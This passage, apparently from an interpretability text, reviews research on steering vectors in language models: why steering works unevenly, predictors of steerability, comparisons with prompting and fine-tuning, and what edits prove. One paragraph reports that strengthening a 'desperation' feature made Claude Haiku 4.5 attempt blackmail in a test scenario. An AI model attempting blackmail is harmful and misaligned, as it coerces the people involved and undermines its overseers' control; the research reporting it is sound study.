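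For each question, they took the score of the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted the score of the other answer at each of the seven strengths, and fitted a line through the results. The slope is the question's steerability. With a slope of 2, adding the vector once raises the difference by 2, which multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the behaviour by e², or about 7.4. A negative slope means that steering makes that answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

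Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, so the unevenness depends more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model. The vectors usually still worked, though less well, when extra instructions encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They carried over best to new prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the new and original prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

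### Predicting which behaviours respond

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the activations, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection. Each vector was built from 250 pairs of contrasting prompts and tested on 500 other questions. The study compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as adding instructions or worked examples. Depending on the format, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

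Two properties of the training activations predicted success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each training pair. Suppose one dataset has the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both average to the steering vector (1, 0), but the cosine similarities are 0.98 in the first dataset and 0.32 in the second, where the vector describes neither pair well. The differences within pairs were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity is the steering vector's length divided by theirs, so about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

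The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. In the least steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped heavily. A linear classifier could still separate them along a different direction, but this is weak evidence of a linear representation because there were only 1,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

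|v|² ÷ (V₊ + V₋)

where v is the steering vector and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. A vector of length 2 and a variance of 4 in each group give 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Across all models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or for the layer. Directional agreement did almost as well, while the number of dimensions that the differences occupy was a poor predictor.

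Both measures take little extra compute because they use only the activations already needed to build the vector. Both studies tested multiple-choice answers, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee that steered text will read well.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with fine-tuning and with simply asking the model to write about a concept, such as baseball. They tested 500 concepts on two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original instruction and fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. For the steering methods, they used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to score the method. They also measured how well most of the methods detect the concept in a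 text.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small addition to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

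The linear probe detects concepts about as well as any other method but steers worse than nearly all of them, as we would expect from the distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors. Prompting gained more from model size. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model but scored at most 0.63 on the larger one, where prompting scored about 1.07.

Autoencoders scored low partly because of their labels, which a language model had written and which often described single words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched dictionary entries to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped entries with little expected effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. With these entries, autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on Gemma 2 9B but scored below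 prompting. The comparison somewhat overstates how well autoencoders perform, because keeping only the best matches leaves out concepts for which the dictionary has no good entry. But it does show that a usable direction can score poorly when its entry is badly labelled.

### Contaminated directions

One reason steering may work unevenly is that the vector contains more than the intended concept, as a confounded difference of means does. Tan and colleagues found a case of this in their data. They had balanced the training questions so that "A" and "B" were the intended answer equally often, but steering still worked much better in some datasets when the intended answer was "A", and in others when it was "B". They found similar gaps between "Yes" and "No".

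A bias of this kind can produce reversals on half of the questions. Suppose steering raises the score of the intended answer by 0.5, and separately raises the score of "A" relative to "B" by 1. The total effect is 1.5 when "A" is the intended answer and −0.5 when "B" is. The average is 0.5, so the vector appears to work. In some datasets the answer labels accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

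Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the explanation on artificial activations whose true direction they knew. Each activation was the target feature plus a random selection of overlapping noise features, and they estimated the target by difference of means. How closely the estimate matched the true direction correlated strongly with the signal-to-noise ratio (0.91), weakly with the number of active noise features (−0.33), and hardly at all with the largest overlap between features. A low signal-to-noise ratio in a real model may therefore be a sign that the estimated direction is wrong. The test didn't involve steering a model, so the link to behaviour is an inference.

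Braun's comparison of prompt formats suggests that cleaner training data would help less than hoped. Different formats produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format was consistently better, and mostly the same datasets were hard to steer with all of them. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to any single direction.

### Overlapping features and non-linear layers

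Even a perfectly estimated steering vector can disturb other features, because features in superposition overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes an explanation of uneven steering based on this overlap. For a given prompt, the paper compares the activation vector at the last token with the one produced when the prompt also asks for the concept. The difference between the two is the ideal change to the activation for that prompt, and its direction is the central axis of the cylinder.

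An ordinary steering vector, averaged over many prompts, has one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it. The hypothesis summarises the perpendicular part by its position on a plane perpendicular to the axis. Steering works early in sectors of the plane where this part favours the target concept over its competitors, and late or not at all in sectors where it favours the competitors.

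We can measure how far a vector deviates from the axis but can't predict from the axis which sector it will land in. When there are more features than dimensions, different mixtures of features can produce the same difference, just as (0.6, 0.8) could come from one feature or two in the earlier compressed sensing example.

In tests with 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, shrinking the sideways part meant the concept appeared only with stronger steering, but it also kept the text coherent for longer. Prompts with similar axes didn't tend to need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). In the conference slides for *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) concludes that trends over many prompts are reliable but single outcomes are not.

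The missing correlation is what the hypothesis predicts, but so would any theory in which the required strength depends on something other than the axis. Overlap also can't produce uneven results by itself. If the later layers only took dot products, adding v would change a reading b · x by b · v on every prompt, whatever x was. A side effect would then be equally large everywhere. For the same vector to help on one prompt and hurt on another, there generally has to be a non-linear step after it. (The push towards "A" is an exception, because there it is the intended answer that changes from question to question.)

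A small example shows how overlap and non-linearity combine. Suppose one later neuron promotes the desired answer, another opposes it, and each responds only to the amount by which its reading exceeds 1. The steering vector adds 0.5 to the first neuron's reading and, because of overlap, 0.3 to the second's.

| Prompt | Promoting reading | Opposing reading | Change in the answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
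| 1 | 0.9 → 1.4 | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.9 → 1.2 | −0.2 |

Before steering, all three prompts give a score of 0, so nothing in the output would tell a user which of them will respond.

### Two features for green

A direction's effect depends on which later features it feeds. A note in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* gives an example using features from a cross-layer transcoder (a transcoder whose units can write to several later layers). When a model has to name the colour of grass in one word, two of the active features look almost identical. Both respond to green in similar passages of code, directly promote words for green, and lie in similar middle layers. Yet suppressing Feature B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing Feature A leaves it unchanged.

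Their connections explain the difference. Feature A mostly feeds later features that write hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software. Feature B feeds features that name colours in many languages, including a feature that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore expected Feature A to matter when a prompt asked for a hex code. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

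They then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. The score is the correct feature's position in the ranking, rescaled so that 0 is first place and 1 is last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
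|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding the connections improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). In a group of five, that moves the correct feature from an average position of about 2.8 to 2.4. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups.

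The researchers also compared several features related to desperation in the blackmail scenario. Strengthening one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The effective feature fed later features about experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others fed features about discussing it. This bears on Peiris's question of what the "desperate" vector stands for, because two directions can both be labelled "desperation" based on the texts that activate them and still affect behaviour very differently.

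### Too much, or in the wrong place

A large enough steering vector pushes activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength always made responses follow the instruction less well. When they steered at earlier layers, the concept also became less prominent beyond a certain strength, so a longer vector doesn't always produce more of the concept.

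But excessive strength probably did not cause most of the reversals. Braun measured them at a strength of 1, which shifts activations only by the distance from the average without the behaviour to the average with it.

The choice of layer also matters. On Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. But Tan and colleagues tried every layer first and found that the same one worked best for most datasets. Their reversals happened at that layer, so choosing a better layer wouldn't have removed them.

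### Making the push depend on the input

If a fixed steering strength suits some inputs and not others, an obvious remedy is to vary it with the input. Hsu and colleagues keep the steering direction fixed and set its strength to w · x + k, the same form as the gates for combining languages and behaviours. They learn w and k at each layer from only ten example responses. They compared this method with the best fixed strength on 11 tasks.

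| Model | Fixed strength | Strength varies with context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 58.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 88.0% |

Varying the strength helped a great deal with some complex tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step maths and from 43% to 65% on translation. Success at avoiding repetition rose from 58.5% to about 94%. Fixed strengths worked almost as well for shifting sentiment (86% against 87.5%) and slightly better for ornate vocabulary. On Llama 3.1 8B, learning the strength took about three minutes, compared with 65 to search for a fixed one. On three of the four models, the method beat two kinds of fine-tuning that used the same ten examples.

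It is less clear how much the direction itself contributes. With learned strengths, a random direction reached 72.4% on Qwen 2.5 7B, more than the concept direction achieved at a fixed strength. On the other three models, random directions with learned strengths scored 5 to 11 points below the concept direction at a fixed strength, but about twice as high as random directions at a fixed strength. A strength that depends on x lets the method pass information about the input to later layers, so the method is in effect a very small form of fine-tuning.

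Another remedy is to compute the steering vector in a larger space. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) multiply the activation vector by a random matrix to get a vector with 8,192 or 16,384 entries, then apply a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. They compute the difference of means in this space, add it to the transformed activation, and map the result back to the original space.

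The non-linear step can give different averages to groups that started with the same average, such as the black and white discs in the simplified Othello example. Black discs gave the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs gave (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose one row of the random matrix is (1, 1). Its dot products with the activations are 2 and −2 for black and 0 for both white activations. A leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers turns the −2 into −1, so the black average becomes 0.5 while the white average stays at 0.

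Mapping back also makes the push depend on the input. The method doubles the negative entries to undo the leaky ReLU, so the same addition moves a negative entry twice as far as a positive one.

The measured gains are mostly small. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its main score combines truthfulness with informativeness. On Llama 3 8B, steering at every token raised this score from 34.9 to 37.1 with an ordinary mean-based method and to 39.1 with the new method. On Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 38.5 to 40.6 and 42.2, respectively, but the share of true answers fell from 70% to 62.5%, so the improvement came from more informative answers. The test used only part of a set of 81 questions.

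On multiple-choice questions, subtracting vectors improved on ordinary steering more than adding them did. Subtracting the hallucination vector in Gemma 2 9B lowered the probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.29 to 0.08, whereas ordinary steering lowered it only to 0.24. Adding vectors beat ordinary steering on five of six behaviours, but usually by 0.05 or less.

The cylindrical account hasn't yet led to its own steering method. It suggests removing the sideways part of a steering vector, but finding the axis for a new prompt requires running the model with an explicit request for the concept, and a user who can make that request may not need to steer.

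### What a successful edit proves

When adding a vector changes a model's behaviour as intended, it shows that the later layers can turn that vector into the behaviour, but not that the model produces the behaviour this way without intervention. For example, nobody would conclude from Hsu and colleagues' results with random directions that a random direction is the model's representation of step-by-step reasoning.

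Comparing a vector with random ones of the same length removes part of this doubt, provided the random vectors get the same amount of tuning. In tests by Hsu and colleagues on Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned concept directions reached 86.5%, while random directions reached 32% at a fixed strength and 72.4% with equal tuning.

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a subtler problem, the subspace illusion, which can arise when patching along a direction. Patching here means running the model on two prompts and replacing one activation vector's component along the direction with the other's. The result can mislead even though the inserted value comes from a real prompt, which makes patching look safer than adding a vector. This is because the direction can combine a part that varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers with another part that affects the output but is normally inactive.

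Suppose the activation vector is (−1, 0) on a prompt about Rome and (1, 0) on one about Paris. The first entry has no effect on later layers, and a positive second entry makes the model answer "Paris". Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71) replaces the Rome activation's component in that direction, −0.71, with the Paris activation's, 0.71. This adds 1.41 times the direction, or (1, 1), to the Rome activation, giving (0, 1), so the model answers "Paris". The second entry was zero on both prompts, so the patch has activated a route that neither prompt used.

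Copying the whole activation vector from the Paris prompt exposes the problem in this example, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. Patching along either entry alone also has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported illusions of this kind in real language models, both in a task that requires identifying who receives an object and in factual recall.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others showed that explanations most researchers would find reasonable can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition may reject correct accounts. They also attributed the practical cases to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is mainly about when a direction counts as an illusion. The Paris example doesn't depend on the answer, because the one entry that matters in the edited activation has a value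 the model didn't produce on either prompt.

To show that the model normally uses a direction, we therefore also need evidence from its behaviour without edits. The activations' component along the direction should vary across ordinary prompts and predict what the model does. Removing that variation should weaken the behaviour, as suppressing Feature B did for the colour of grass. In the Paris example, the part of the direction that affects the output would fail this test because activations never vary along it.

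### What a failed edit proves

A failed edit is also easy to overinterpret. Feature A determined the model's answer on the hex-code prompt, but suppressing it had no effect on the model's answer about the colour of grass. A researcher who tested only the grass prompt might have dismissed the feature as irrelevant to the model's output. Similarly, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language a model named but not the language it wrote in.

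When steering fails, the vector itself may be the cause. In *AxBench*, linear probes scored 0.098 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 on the same concepts, models and layers. Anyone who had tried only the probe vectors might have concluded that the models don't use directions for these concepts. Redundancy can also hide an effect, as it did when researchers removed only one of the six neurons involved in predicting "an".

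A null result is more informative when the same edit has worked elsewhere. Suppressing Feature A changed the hex code, so we know the edit was strong enough and reached a part of the network that can affect the output. Its failure to change the answer about grass is then good evidence that the model answers that question through a different mechanism.
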